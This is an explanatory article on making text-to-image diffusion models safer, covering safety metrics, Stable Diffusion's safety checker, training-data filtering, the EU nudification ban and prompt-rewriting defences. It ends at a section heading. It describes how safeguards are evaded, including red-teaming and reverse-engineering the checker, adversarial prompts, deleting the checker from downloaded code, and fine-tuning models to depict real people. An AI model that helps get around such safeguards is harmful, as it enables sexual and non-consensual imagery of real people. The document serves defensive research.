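# Making diffusion models safer at low cost without losing output quality

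## How diffusion models generate images, and how safety, quality and cost are measured

A diffusion model starts from random noise and removes it over many steps until an image, a video or a passage of text remains. Text-to-image models take a written prompt and return a matching picture. The best studied of these is Stable Diffusion, which is openly downloadable. Such models learned from huge collections of web images, including sexual and violent ones, and can reproduce what they learned. Developers have tried many ways to prevent this, but each one takes time to set up, slows down image generation, or produces pictures that are worse or stray from what a harmless user asked for.

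### From noise to picture

Training consists of spoiling images and teaching a network to repair them. The procedure takes a training image $x_0$ and mixes it with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $t$ counts how far the spoiling has gone, and $\alpha_t$ shrinks from nearly 1 towards 0 as $t$ grows, so the image is slightly grainy at the start and pure static at the end. The denoiser receives the spoiled image together with $t$ and has to predict the noise that went in. In older models it is a U-Net, a network that shrinks an image and expands it again; many newer ones use a transformer. Training adjusts its weights $\theta$ to make the squared error small on average:

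$$L = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t)\rVert^2\right]$$

To generate an image, the program works in reverse, starting from pure static. The denoiser predicts the noise in it, a sampling rule subtracts part of that noise, and the slightly cleaner result goes back into the denoiser for the next step. The steps must run one after another, which makes generation slow. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual number of steps as 25 to 1,000, and notes that an earlier model working directly on pixels needed about five days on one high-end graphics processor (GPU) to make 50,000 images.

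Latent diffusion models, such as Stable Diffusion, reduce computation by denoising a compressed version of the image. They use an autoencoder, a pair of networks trained together. The encoder shrinks the image to a small grid of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder restores the image from that grid. If the encoder shrinks each side by a factor of 8, a 512 by 512 pixel image becomes a 64 by 64 grid, with 64 times fewer positions to process. All the denoising happens on this grid, and the decoder runs once at the end. This matters for safety because an ordinary image classifier can't be used to check the image until the decoder has run.

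### How the prompt steers the image

The prompt enters through a text encoder, a separate network that turns it into a list of vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Stable Diffusion takes its text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to give matching pictures and captions similar vectors. The denoiser reads the prompt's vectors in its cross-attention layers. In the notation of Rombach and colleagues, with $\varphi(z_t)$ for the features of the half-finished latent and $\tau(y)$ for the prompt's vectors, each such layer computes

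$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V,\qquad Q=W_Q\,\varphi(z_t),\quad K=W_K\,\tau(y),\quad V=W_V\,\tau(y)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors. Every position in the image has a query vector in $Q$, and every word has a key in $K$ and a value in $V$. The layer compares a position's query with all the keys, turns the results into weights that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. So the key matrix $W_K$ governs how strongly a word bears on each part of the picture, and the value matrix $W_V$ governs what the word contributes there. Several of the cheapest safety edits change nothing except these two matrices.

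Cross-attention alone tends to give a loose match between prompt and picture. Nearly all systems therefore add classifier-free guidance, which Ho and Salimans (2022) introduced in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*. During training, the procedure now and then hides the condition from the denoiser (for text prompts, it substitutes an empty caption), so that one network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without. Hiding it 10% or 20% of the time worked about equally well in their tests, and 50% worked worse. At generation time the sampler combines the two predictions:

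$$\tilde\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing) + s\,\bigl[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(z_t,\varnothing)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in the prediction due to the prompt $c$. When the guidance scale $s$ is 1, the formula gives the ordinary prediction for the prompt. A larger $s$ moves the prediction further in the same direction, which makes the images fit the prompt better and resemble one another more. A common setting for Stable Diffusion is 7.5.

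Guidance doubles the computation because each step has to evaluate the denoiser twice, as Ho and Salimans point out. An image that takes 50 steps therefore takes 100 evaluations, and a safeguard that needs a third prediction at every step raises this to 150. A negative prompt adds no evaluations. It replaces the empty caption with a description of unwanted content, so that guidance pushes the image away from that content.

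### The harms at issue, and why word lists fail

Research on these safeguards concentrates on images that are not safe for work (NSFW). Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, compared 13 methods on nudity, violence and horror, and counted self-harm as violence because it looks similar. They left out hateful and extremist imagery because it depends on context and often has no distinctive look. Most of the methods had been tested only on nudity in their original papers. Fake sexual pictures of real people and copies of protected artwork are also concerns, but figures for "unsafe images" in this literature usually count nudity, and often violence too.

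Blocking prompts that contain forbidden words, or filtering them by a score of their wording, takes little computation. To test how well wording predicts the resulting image, Chen and colleagues ran four sets of risky prompts through Stable Diffusion 1.4, had three people label each image, and used the majority label. The largest set, Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P), contains 4,703 prompts written by real users. They were collected by searching the image-sharing site Lexica for 26 sensitive keywords and phrases. The other three sets are a second collection from Lexica, posts from the message board 4chan, and 30 prompts built on a fixed template. Google's Perspective tool scored each prompt's toxicity from 0 to 1.

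| Prompt set | Prompts | Images | Share of images from prompts scoring 0.5 or more | Unsafe images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I2P | 4,703 | 4,703 | 1.5% | 41.0% |
| 4chan | 500 | 1,500 | 100% | 23.1% |
| Lexica | 404 | 1,212 | 1.2% | 54.4% |
| Template | 30 | 600 | 10.5% | 75.8% |
| All four | 5,637 | 8,015 | 20.6% | 42.3% |

The prompts with the most offensive wording led to unsafe images least often. Prompts scoring under 0.2, which counts as harmless on the Perspective scale, produced unsafe images about 44% of the time, compared with about 47% for those between 0.2 and 0.5 and only 26% for those above 0.5. A filter that refused every prompt scoring 0.5 or higher would have stopped roughly 430 of the 3,400 or so unsafe images, about one in eight, while also blocking some 1,200 harmless ones.

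This doesn't mean that rude prompts are safer, because 1,500 of the 1,649 images in the high-toxicity group come from the 4chan posts, many of which are opinions with nothing in them to draw. A word list tuned to gore and sex would also do better than a general toxicity score on the template prompts, whose phrases are explicit. And since researchers assembled all four sets to provoke the model, 42% is far above the rate for everyday use. The I2P result holds despite these reservations. People wrote those prompts for their own purposes, and nearly all of them score below 0.5, yet two in five produce an unsafe image, since suggestive context and symbolic cues can be enough. Conversely, the word "suicide" by itself tends to produce pictures that are sad but not unsafe.

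### Where a safeguard can act

If wording is a poor guide, the developer has to intervene elsewhere, and can do so in six places. The earliest is the training data. The developer can remove the unsafe images, but this means training the model from scratch, which Chen and colleagues judged too expensive for most uses. The next is the prompt, which a program can refuse, rewrite or adjust before the model receives it. The developer can also retrain the text encoder so that a dangerous phrase no longer produces vectors that lead to a dangerous picture.

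A developer can change the weights of the denoiser, either in the cross-attention matrices alone or in the whole network. Editing the text encoder or the denoiser to stop a trained model from producing a chosen kind of content is called concept erasure. Many of these edits map the unwanted concept to a harmless one, called the anchor concept, so that a prompt for the unwanted concept produces the anchor concept instead. A safeguard can also adjust the predictions at each sampling step without changing any weights. Finally, a classifier can check the finished image and withhold it if it is unsafe.

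Who can undo a safeguard depends on where it is placed. A company that runs the model on its own servers controls every stage. Chen and colleagues warn that anyone who downloads an open model can delete a sampling rule or a final check with a small change to the code. An edit to the weights, however, is part of the downloaded file.

### Counting unsafe images

The usual measure of success is the erasure proportion. If the original model produces $N_{\text{orig}}$ unsafe images on a set of prompts and the altered model produces $N$ on the same set, then

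$$\text{EP} = \frac{N_{\text{orig}} - N}{N_{\text{orig}}}$$

Erasure proportion is the percentage reduction in unsafe outputs after a model is edited. Higher is better, and a negative value means the edit increased unsafe output. Attack success rate is the share of test prompts that still yield unsafe output, so lower is better. The two can give very different impressions of the same result. If the original model produces unsafe images for 40 prompts in 100 and the edited model does so for 10, the erasure proportion is 75% and the attack success rate is 10%. The survey *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) uses the name "erasure success rate" for what is essentially attack success rate, which is confusing because a low value means the erasure worked.

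Researchers mostly report attack success rates for adversarial prompts, which are optimised to get past a safeguard. Safeguards can work much less well against these than against ordinary prompts. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a negative prompt removed 83% of the nude images on I2P but only 6% of those from adversarial prompts. A result on I2P alone therefore measures how well a safeguard works when users aren't trying to defeat it.

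Both measures require classifying images as safe or unsafe, which is nearly always automated because each method is tested on thousands of images. NudeNet detects only exposed body parts. Q16 covers a broader range of inappropriate images and appears in many older papers. CLIP can also serve as a classifier, by comparing how close an image is to a description of violence, for example, and to a neutral phrase. Other options use a model that handles both images and text to answer questions such as whether a picture shows blood.

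Automated safety classifiers make errors large enough to change conclusions. Chen and colleagues compared several with human labels and found that CLIP detected only 35% of violent images. The multi-headed safety classifier (MHSC), which was built for this task, detected 16% of horror images but still reached 74% accuracy, because most pictures contained no horror and it was right about those. The question-answering model Chen and colleagues chose for their benchmark detected 95% of horror images, but its other scores imply that about a quarter of the pictures it flagged as horror were false alarms.

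*SPQR* (Alam, Saadi and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that also tests whether safeguards survive later fine-tuning, dropped Q16 as unreliable and paired NudeNet with LLaVA-Guard, a safety classifier that uses a language model to judge images. On 250 images labeled by three people, the pair wrongly flagged 10% of safe images and missed 11% of unsafe ones. Both error rates were highest for violence, at 14% and 17% respectively.

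Such error rates can distort the measured erasure proportion. If 40% of a model's images were truly unsafe, classifiers with the average error rates of that pair would flag about 42% of its output. If a perfect safeguard then removed every unsafe image, the classifiers would still flag 10%, and the measured erasure proportion would be 76% instead of 100%. The distortion will vary between prompt sets because real errors cluster on particular kinds of picture. Still, a gap of a few points between two methods means little, and figures from papers that use different classifiers are not really comparable.

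### Measuring what happens to harmless requests

Researchers also measure utility, meaning image quality and faithfulness to harmless prompts, because a model that returned a grey square for every prompt would have a perfect erasure proportion. The standard harmless prompts are captions from COCO, a Microsoft collection of photographs of everyday scenes with 80 categories of object. The captions are about a dozen words long. Chen and colleagues used 10,000 of them, and 30,000 is another common choice.

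Quality usually means the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID, which Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues (2017) proposed in *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule*. Inception, an image-recognition network, converts every generated image and every real photograph into a vector of features. For each of the two collections one computes the mean $\mu$ of these vectors and their covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which records how the features spread and vary together. With $r$ for real and $g$ for generated,

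$$\text{FID} = \lVert \mu_r - \mu_g\rVert^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

Two sets of images with identical statistics have an FID of zero, and lower is better. Heusel and colleagues showed that FID rises steadily as one adds noise, blur, black rectangles or swirls to a set of images, or mixes in pictures of the wrong kind. FID also rises when images lack variety, because its formula includes the covariances. Ho and Salimans saw this effect when they increased guidance on a model trained on small images. FID rose from 1.55 at very weak guidance to 26.22 at the strongest setting, though the individual pictures became clearer. A higher FID after a safety edit may therefore mean that the images look worse or only that they are less varied.

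FID takes no account of prompts at all. Shuffle the generated images so that each sits beside someone else's caption, and the score stays exactly the same. Faithfulness needs its own measure, and the usual one is CLIPScore. Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021), in *CLIPScore*, designed it to grade captions for existing images; researchers on image generation use it the other way round. CLIP turns the caption into a vector $\mathbf{c}$ and the image into a vector $\mathbf{v}$, and the score depends on the angle between them:

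$$\text{CLIPScore} = 2.5\cdot\max\bigl(\cos(\mathbf{c},\mathbf{v}),\,0\bigr)$$

The score includes the factor 2.5 because the cosines lie between about 0 and 0.4 in practice. Many safety papers omit it. Alam and colleagues define the score as the plain cosine, and the values near 25 that Chen and colleagues report look like cosines times 100. On that scale, most methods in their comparison score within a few points of each other, and the worst scores 16.4.

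Hessel and colleagues tested CLIPScore on pairs of captions that differed in a single noun phrase, such as "motorcycle" and "bicycle". It scored the correct caption higher 87.2% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. That is good for an automatic test, but it still means about one mistake in eight on simple object swaps. CLIPScore is also a single number, so a drop doesn't show whether the model lost an object, a colour or a count. TIFA partly addresses this by using separate questions to check such details in each image.

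FID and CLIPScore can rank the same methods differently. In the results of Chen and colleagues, one version of Erased Stable Diffusion, which fine-tunes a concept out of the denoiser, had the best FID of all at 17.8 and a CLIPScore of 24.7. The medium setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which steers each generation away from unsafe content, had a worse FID of 24.0 but a better CLIPScore of 25.5. A paper that reports only one of these metrics therefore gives an incomplete measure of utility.

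COCO captions can also miss the damage a safety edit does, because they describe things like kitchens, buses and dogs, while an edit is most likely to damage concepts close to the one it erases. Xie and colleagues give the example of an edit that erases one breed of spaniel and makes the model worse at generating dogs in general. Erasing nudity may similarly damage images of ordinary bodies. Chen and colleagues tested for this by comparing how much each method removed exposed breasts, buttocks and genitals with how much it removed feet, armpits and bellies. One method, SalUn, suppressed the harmless parts more than the sexual ones. Careful studies therefore name retained concepts, which an edit is meant to leave unchanged, and check some that are close to the erased concept.

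### Three kinds of cost

The drawbacks of a safeguard are loss of utility, which affects every harmless request, and two kinds of computing time. One-off preparation is the computing time the developer uses before the safeguard works, and inference overhead is the extra computation that every image then needs. A safeguard can require little of one and a lot of the other.

Chen and colleagues measured how long different methods take to prepare a model to erase a single concept on one GPU, and the times ranged from zero to about ten hours. Methods that act during sampling need no training. Several methods that edit the weights took between one and nine minutes. AdvUnlearn, which retrains the text encoder against adversarial prompts, took the longest, at 604 minutes.

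The order reverses when the methods are compared by time per image. With 40 steps, Chen and colleagues timed AdvUnlearn at 2.67 seconds per image. The other models with edited weights ran at nearly the same speed, because editing changes the values of the weights but not the amount of computation. Safe Latent Diffusion took between 3.69 and 3.79 seconds depending on its setting, about 40% longer than AdvUnlearn.

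AdvUnlearn's ten hours of preparation take about 36,000 seconds, but it then saves about one second per image compared with Safe Latent Diffusion. After roughly 35,000 images, it has used less computing time overall. A hobbyist may never generate that many, but a service that makes a million images a day would do so in under an hour.

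## Stable Diffusion's built-in safeguards: filtered training data and an image checker

Stable Diffusion's first safeguard was an image checker that took little effort to set up and little compute to run. This classifier examines each finished picture and replaces it with a black one if it looks sexual. Stability AI, the company behind the release, announced a version of the model for researchers on 10 August 2022 and opened the model to everyone on 22 August. The developers added the checker only three days before the public release and didn't document how it works. In *Red-Teaming the Stable Diffusion Safety Filter*, Rando, Paleka and colleagues (2022) worked it out from the code.

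### How the checker decides

The checker first passes the finished image through CLIP's image encoder, which turns it into a vector $\mathbf{v}$. It then computes the cosine similarity between $\mathbf{v}$ and each of 17 stored vectors $\mathbf{c}_1,\dots,\mathbf{c}_{17}$. Each stored vector represents an unwanted concept and has its own threshold $\tau_i$. The checker blocks the image if, for at least one of them,

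$$\cos(\mathbf{v},\mathbf{c}_i) > \tau_i - \delta$$

Normally $\delta$ is zero. Three more vectors represent "special care" concepts, and if an image is close to any of them, $\delta$ becomes positive. This lowers all 17 thresholds, so the checker is more likely to block the image.

The developers made each stored vector by running a word or phrase for a concept through CLIP's text encoder, so the vector for a picture of a naked person should be close to the one for "nudity". This method didn't require training a new classifier. The developers published the vectors without the words, and told Rando and colleagues that they wanted to limit users' exposure to explicit content. The researchers recovered the words by encoding lists of explicit terms and looking for matches. They found exact matches for 15 of the 17 concepts and near-perfect matches for the other two. All 17 concern nudity or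 sex, and the three special care concepts describe children.

The checker adds little computation. The denoiser runs about 100 times for a typical image, while the checker runs one network once and then makes 20 comparisons between vectors. The checker doesn't change the pictures that pass, so the only loss of utility comes from harmless pictures it blocks by mistake, each of which wastes a whole generation.

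Rando and colleagues found some of these false alarms without searching systematically. When they asked for a photograph of Donald Trump jumping into a pool in a swimsuit, the checker blocked 8 of 15 images, though none were explicit. It blocked nothing when they replaced Trump with Joe Biden, Penélope Cruz, "a man" or "a woman". CLIP places pictures of Trump, and some abstract images, close to one of the stored vectors. These few examples can't establish the overall rate of false alarms, which may well be low, but they show that the rate varies by subject, so an average would hide subjects that the checker blocks about half the time.

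The gaps in coverage are more serious. The checker let through every violent or gory image the researchers tried, including violence against children, because none of its 17 concepts covers violence or gore. It also let through about half of the sexually explicit images generated from one of their prompts.

Chen and colleagues collected human labels for images generated from risky prompts. Of these images, 42% were unsafe, but only 16% showed nudity. Even a perfect nudity checker would therefore have missed 62% of the unsafe images, for an erasure proportion of 38%. Adding stored vectors for violence would take minutes, but CLIP misses most violent images. For DALL·E 3, OpenAI trained separate classifiers for themes such as pornography and violence. A check can also run inside a loop that rewrites the prompt, as in prompt projection, instead of replacing the image with a black square.

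### Filtering the training data

Rando and colleagues thought removing sensitive images from the training data would probably work much better than any check on the output, though they didn't test this. To filter a training set, a developer runs a classifier over every image, discards those that score above a threshold, and trains the model on the rest. This adds no computation when the model generates images, and the model has no separate safety component that a user could switch off.

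It is difficult to decide how much training data to discard. OpenAI removed every image containing people from the training data of GLIDE, an early text-to-image model. This is a thorough way to prevent nude pictures, but it also gives up ordinary pictures of people.

Stability AI tried a less drastic version with Stable Diffusion 2 in November 2022. Its training images came from LAION-5B, a collection of about five billion captioned images, and LAION's own classifier estimated the probability that each was pornographic. According to its model card, the company set the threshold at 0.1, so it discarded even images that the classifier considered 85% likely to be harmless. Many of the discarded images were harmless pictures of people, and users complained that the new model drew human figures badly.

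Stability AI acknowledged the problem when it released version 2.1 two weeks later. It had trained the model for another 55,000 steps with the old threshold of 0.1, and then for 155,000 steps with a threshold of 0.98, which excludes only images that the classifier scores as almost certainly pornographic. This change returned images scoring between 0.1 and 0.98 to the training data.

Retraining takes far more compute than any other safeguard for an existing model. According to Stability AI's model card, training version 2 took 200,000 hours on A100 GPUs. That is roughly 20,000 times what AdvUnlearn needs. A company that is about to train a new model anyway only has to run the classifier over its images. But if the filter is too loose, the company has to train again, and if it is too strict, the company has to do at least what Stability AI did for version 2.1. Classifier errors are therefore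 much harder to fix here than in a checker, where the developer can change a threshold in seconds.

### What version 2.1 achieved

Chen and colleagues also ran their four sets of risky prompts through version 2.1. The table gives its erasure proportion relative to version 1.4.

| Theme | I2P | 4chan | Lexica | Template | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 12.3% | −2.5% | −5.2% | −16.3% | 3.9% |
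| Violence | 17.9% | 3.7% | 5.0% | −49.6% | 2.6% |
| Horror | 4.9% | −9.7% | 2.9% | −29.5% | −1.4% |
| Any of the three | 8.7% | −6.7% | −0.6% | −14.3% | 2.2% |

An overall reduction of 2% is very small for the most expensive method available. On the same benchmark, a negative prompt removed 72% of unsafe images without any training. Nudity is the fairest category for judging a filter aimed at pornography, and even there the reduction was only 4%.

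This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering, because version 2.1 also has a new text encoder and a retrained denoiser, so the two versions can turn the same prompt into quite different pictures. Violent images from the template prompts rose by half, which a pornography filter can hardly explain. The newer model may follow explicit wording more closely, or a few prompts may have skewed the result, since the set has only 30. The benchmark also didn't test the strict filter, because the last stage of training used a loose threshold. Isolating the filter's effect would require training two models that differ only in the filter, which few research groups could afford at this scale.

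The result shows that a developer can filter the training data and still release a model that produces about as many unsafe images as its predecessor. Filtering has nevertheless remained standard. In its 2024 model card for Stable Diffusion 3.5, Stability AI says the training data was filtered but warns that this doesn't guarantee the removal of all harmful content. Black Forest Labs says in its 2025 model card for FLUX.1 Kontext, an image-editing model, that it filtered the training data for several kinds of NSFW content. It then fine-tuned the model against sexual images of children and of people who haven't consented, and its licence requires anyone running the model to filter the output or review it by hand. Neither card gives a threshold or a count of unsafe images before and after filtering, so outsiders can't tell how much the filtering contributes.

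### Why a separate checker doesn't bind whoever holds the weights

The image checker is a separate network from the denoiser and decoder, which produce the same picture whether or not the checker runs. The surrounding program uses one line of code to send the picture to the checker before displaying it. Anyone who downloads the model can delete that line, so a company can enforce the check only by running the program on its own servers.

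A filter required by a licence works only if developers install it. *Unmoderated by Design* (Bouchaud and Semenzin, 2026), a study for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, examined how often they do so on Hugging Face, the main platform for sharing open models. It covered Spaces, which are free demonstrations that let anyone run a model in a browser. In June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin collected up to 100 of the most-liked Spaces for each of 14 generative tasks, then used a language model to read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% of these checked their output, and none checked users' prompts or input pictures. Those that checked their output typically used Stable Diffusion's original checker from 2022.

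A missing check would matter little if the models themselves refused, so the researchers also tested nine models behind the top-ranked image-editing Spaces. Seven of them complied when given an AI-generated picture of a person and a plainly worded request to undress that person. *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026) says that Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT refuse such requests. Both companies run these systems on their own servers, where users can't remove the safeguards.

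Bouchaud and Semenzin put up their own image-editing Spaces to learn what people ask for. The Spaces recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. In a week, they collected 1,081 different requests in 33 languages. A second model classified 73% of them as sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the uploaded picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

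The authors regard 73% as a lower bound because nothing about their Spaces advertised sexual content, but the true share could be lower. Every request failed, so some users probably reworded theirs and tried again, and removing duplicates wouldn't necessarily catch these repeats. People whom other services had refused may also have been overrepresented. Still, a large share of the requests to these unremarkable tools were for the kind of harmful content that the missing checks could have reduced.

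Safeguards inside the weights are harder to remove, but they aren't permanent either, because anyone with the weights can train the model further. *Deepfakes on Demand*, a 2025 study of Hugging Face and a similar site called Civitai, identified almost 35,000 downloadable variants of image models made to depict particular people. Users had downloaded them almost 15 million times since November 2022. Their makers started from Stable Diffusion and FLUX models. Of the variants, 96% targeted women, and many showed signs of being intended for producing intimate images without consent.

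### What the EU ban requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) has banned some of these tools since 2 December 2026. It amends the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. The ban covers child sexual abuse material and realistic material that shows an identifiable person's intimate parts, or shows that person in sexually explicit activity, without their explicit consent.

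A company may not supply a system intended to make such material. The ban also covers a general-purpose image generator if the prohibited material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" without significant technical modification of the system, and the system lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards to reliably prevent this and to correct misuse that comes to light. Anyone using a system breaks the law only if their purpose is to make such material.

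The regulation doesn't prescribe a particular safeguard, but its recitals list data cleaning, refusal training, prompt guardrails and content filtering among the options. Safeguards count as adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely, even when users try to get around them in foreseeable ways. A supplier therefore needs evidence that its safeguard works.

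This standard is difficult for openly downloadable models to meet. Skipping a checker is hardly a significant technical modification, so a removable checker alone may not satisfy the law. However, under the recitals, which corrective measures are reasonable depends partly on how the developer distributes the system, including whether it is released as open source. How regulators will balance these two considerations is still unclear.

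The ban also has a different target from the Stable Diffusion checker. A nude picture of an invented adult is legal under these rules, and so is one made with the subject's consent, but the checker is designed to block both. It examines only the output, so it can't determine whether a picture shows a real person. In *Automated Detection of NCII Capability*, Bouchaud and Faddoul (2026) propose comparing the face in the uploaded picture with the face in the result, and flagging cases where the face has stayed the same and the content has become sexual. They built a system that tests Spaces with this method and found several that could undress people. The method needs an arbitrary threshold for how similar two faces must be, and it can miss sexualised pictures of people who are still dressed. It also doesn't work when the user names a celebrity without uploading a picture, though 96% of the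 relevant requests in the AI Forensics experiment concerned people who weren't public figures.

Fines for breaking the EU's ban on AI "nudification" can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to NewsIreland.EU's *EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (2026). On the day the ban took effect, nine of the ten most popular "nudification" sites were still available in the EU. The ten sites had drawn more than 38 million visits in October, over six million of them from the EU. The European Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they are preventing the spread of these tools.

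## Prompt projection: rewriting only the risky requests

Prompt projection replaces a risky prompt with a similar one that should produce a harmless picture, and leaves all other prompts alone. An image checker, by contrast, can only withhold a finished picture. *SPOT* (Lee, Yoon and Kang, 2026) presents a prompt projection system and supports it with a theorem about how much any safeguard must change a model's output.

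### How much change safety requires

A model can produce many different pictures from one prompt, because each run starts from different noise. For a prompt $c$, let $G^*(\cdot\mid c)$ be the distribution of the original model's images and $G(\cdot\mid c)$ the distribution with a safeguard in place. Suppose a classifier gives each image $x$ an unsafety score $U(x)$ between 0 and 1. The unsafety of the prompt is the average score of its images:

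$$u(G\mid c)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim G(\cdot\mid c)}[U(x)]$$

If the classifier only answers yes or no, this is the share of the prompt's images that are unsafe.

The theorem compares unsafety with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions $P$ and $Q$ give to any set of images $A$:

$$\mathrm{TV}(P,Q)=\sup_A\,\lvert P(A)-Q(A)\rvert$$

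It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no images in common. It also equals the smallest share of images one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. For every prompt,

$$u(G\mid c)\;\ge\;u(G^*\mid c)-\mathrm{TV}\bigl(G(\cdot\mid c),\,G^*(\cdot\mid c)\bigr)$$

In words, a safeguard can't reduce a prompt's unsafety by more than it shifts the distribution of that prompt's images.

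The proof is short. With a yes-or-no classifier, the unsafe images form one particular set $A$, and the difference on one set can't exceed the largest difference over all sets. For a graded score, let $A_t$ be the set of images that score at least $t$. The average score equals the integral of the probability of $A_t$ as $t$ runs from 0 to 1, so

$$\bigl\lvert u(G\mid c)-u(G^*\mid c)\bigr\rvert\le\int_0^1\bigl\lvert G(A_t\mid c)-G^*(A_t\mid c)\bigr\rvert\,dt\le\mathrm{TV}\bigl(G(\cdot\mid c),G^*(\cdot\mid c)\bigr)$$

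The last step holds because the integrand never exceeds the total variation distance and the interval has length 1.

Reducing a prompt's unsafety to a target $\tau$ therefore takes a shift of at least $u(G^*\mid c)-\tau$, or no shift if the prompt already meets the target. This minimum depends on the images generated from the prompt rather than its wording, so a mildly worded I2P prompt may still need a large shift.

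Suppose 1% of prompts produce unsafe images 60% of the time and the rest never do. Average unsafety is 0.01 × 0.6 = 0.006, and removing all of it requires an average shift of at least 0.006. A safeguard could achieve this minimum by replacing only the unsafe images, which would shift the risky prompts by 0.6 and the other 99% by zero. The theorem doesn't require harmless pictures to get worse, so when a real safeguard degrades them, the cause is its own imprecision.

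Lee and colleagues plotted many methods and found that those with the fewest inappropriate images also tended to change the original model's images for COCO captions the most. They regard this trend as consistent with the theorem, but the theorem can't explain it because COCO captions need almost no shift. The trend is better evidence that existing methods change the images for the wrong prompts.

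The theorem also doesn't show that rewriting is better than blocking. Total variation depends on how many images change, not on what replaces them, so a perfect checker that replaced every unsafe image with a black square would also achieve the minimum. The argument for rewriting is that users get a picture they can use.

### How SPOT rewrites a prompt

Finding the exact nearest safe prompt would require generating many images for every possible rewrite. SPOT (Selective Prompt Projection) instead uses a language model to compare the rewrites as text, and generates an image only from the best one.

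The language model is a version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters. It proposes 16 rewrites, with instructions to keep the main subjects, composition, background and style and to change only the unsafe parts. It then judges each candidate by choosing between A for safe and B for unsafe. SPOT turns the probabilities of the two letters into a score, $\hat u = p_B/(p_A+p_B)$, and picks the candidate $c'$ with the lowest value of

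$$J(c')=d(c,c')+\alpha\,\max\bigl(\hat u(c')-\tau,\,0\bigr)$$

Here $d$ is the angle between the two prompts' sentence embeddings, which are vectors that represent their meaning. The defaults are $\tau=0.05$ and $\alpha=20$.

The original prompt is one of the candidates in the first round, and its distance from itself is zero. If it scores 0.05 or less, its $J$ is zero and no rewrite can have a lower one, so SPOT leaves harmless prompts unchanged. For risky prompts, safety matters far more than similarity, because the angle cannot exceed about 3.14 and a score of 0.21 already adds a larger penalty. Similarity therefore mostly decides between rewrites that are about equally safe.

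The search can continue from the chosen rewrite for up to three rounds. The image model then generates a picture, and a second seven-billion-parameter model that can read images scores it in the same way. SPOT returns the picture if it scores 0.05 or less, and otherwise starts again with new rewrites. It needed 1.78 attempts on average. Every attempt failed for 3.6% of prompts, and in those cases SPOT returns the last picture anyway. A company could instead withhold the picture and refuse the request.

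Lee and colleagues tested whether the text score could replace the image check by generating pictures from 1,000 unsafe prompts without rewriting them. Only 4.4% of the pictures passed the check. Among the 50 prompts with the lowest text scores, 58% passed, so the text score is useful for choosing candidates, but the image check is still needed to approve them.

The same test suggests the image check is very strict. Other classifiers flag only about half of the images from such prompts, yet this check rejected over 95%. It probably rejects many images that most people would accept, and each rejection requires another round of rewriting and generation.

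### Other ways to screen prompts

*Value-Aligned Prompt Moderation via Zero-Shot Agentic Rewriting for Safe Image Generation* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes VALOR, which uses fixed tests to decide which prompts to rewrite. It looks for forbidden words, similarity to a list of unsafe phrases, and things that are offensive only in combination, such as pole dancing in a congress. A grammar parser catches prompts like "naked running is forbidden", which can produce naked runners because image models are bad at depicting a prohibition.

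A language model then rewrites the flagged prompts, with different instructions for each kind of problem. If a classifier still labels the picture unsafe, VALOR adds a phrase specifying an illustration style to the prompt and generates the picture again.

A prompt detector blocks the prompts it flags without rewriting them. *Latent Guard* (Liu, Khakzar and colleagues, 2024) trained one that works like a word list but compares meanings instead of spellings. It passes the vectors from the image model's text encoder through a small added network, which uses cross-attention to pick out the words in the prompt that relate to a given forbidden concept. If the result is close enough to the concept's own vector, the detector blocks the prompt.

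Liu and colleagues trained the network on pairs of prompts written by a language model. One prompt in each pair contains a concept, as in "a man gets murdered", and the other replaces it with something harmless, as in "a man gets kissed". Training pulls the first towards the vector for "murder" and pushes the second away from it. An operator can later add concepts to the list without retraining.

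On prompts that named a forbidden concept outright, Latent Guard was right 86.8% of the time and a plain word list 80.5%. When the prompts used synonyms, Latent Guard's accuracy was 82.8%, while the word list's fell to 54.9%, barely better than guessing. Latent Guard did almost as well on concepts missing from its training data. Its accuracy dropped to 70.1% on a mixture of mildly worded I2P prompts and harmless captions.

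Even 86.8% is low for a detector that blocks requests. Half of the test prompts were unsafe, but in practice most requests are harmless. If 1% of 10,000 requests were risky and the error rate were the same for both kinds, the detector would stop 87 risky requests and about 1,300 harmless ones. The true number of false alarms should be lower, because the harmless test prompts were close copies of unsafe ones. An operator can also reduce false alarms by relaxing the threshold, but the detector would then miss more risky requests. False alarms do less harm in a rewriting system, since the user still gets a picture.

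### Results on the same prompts

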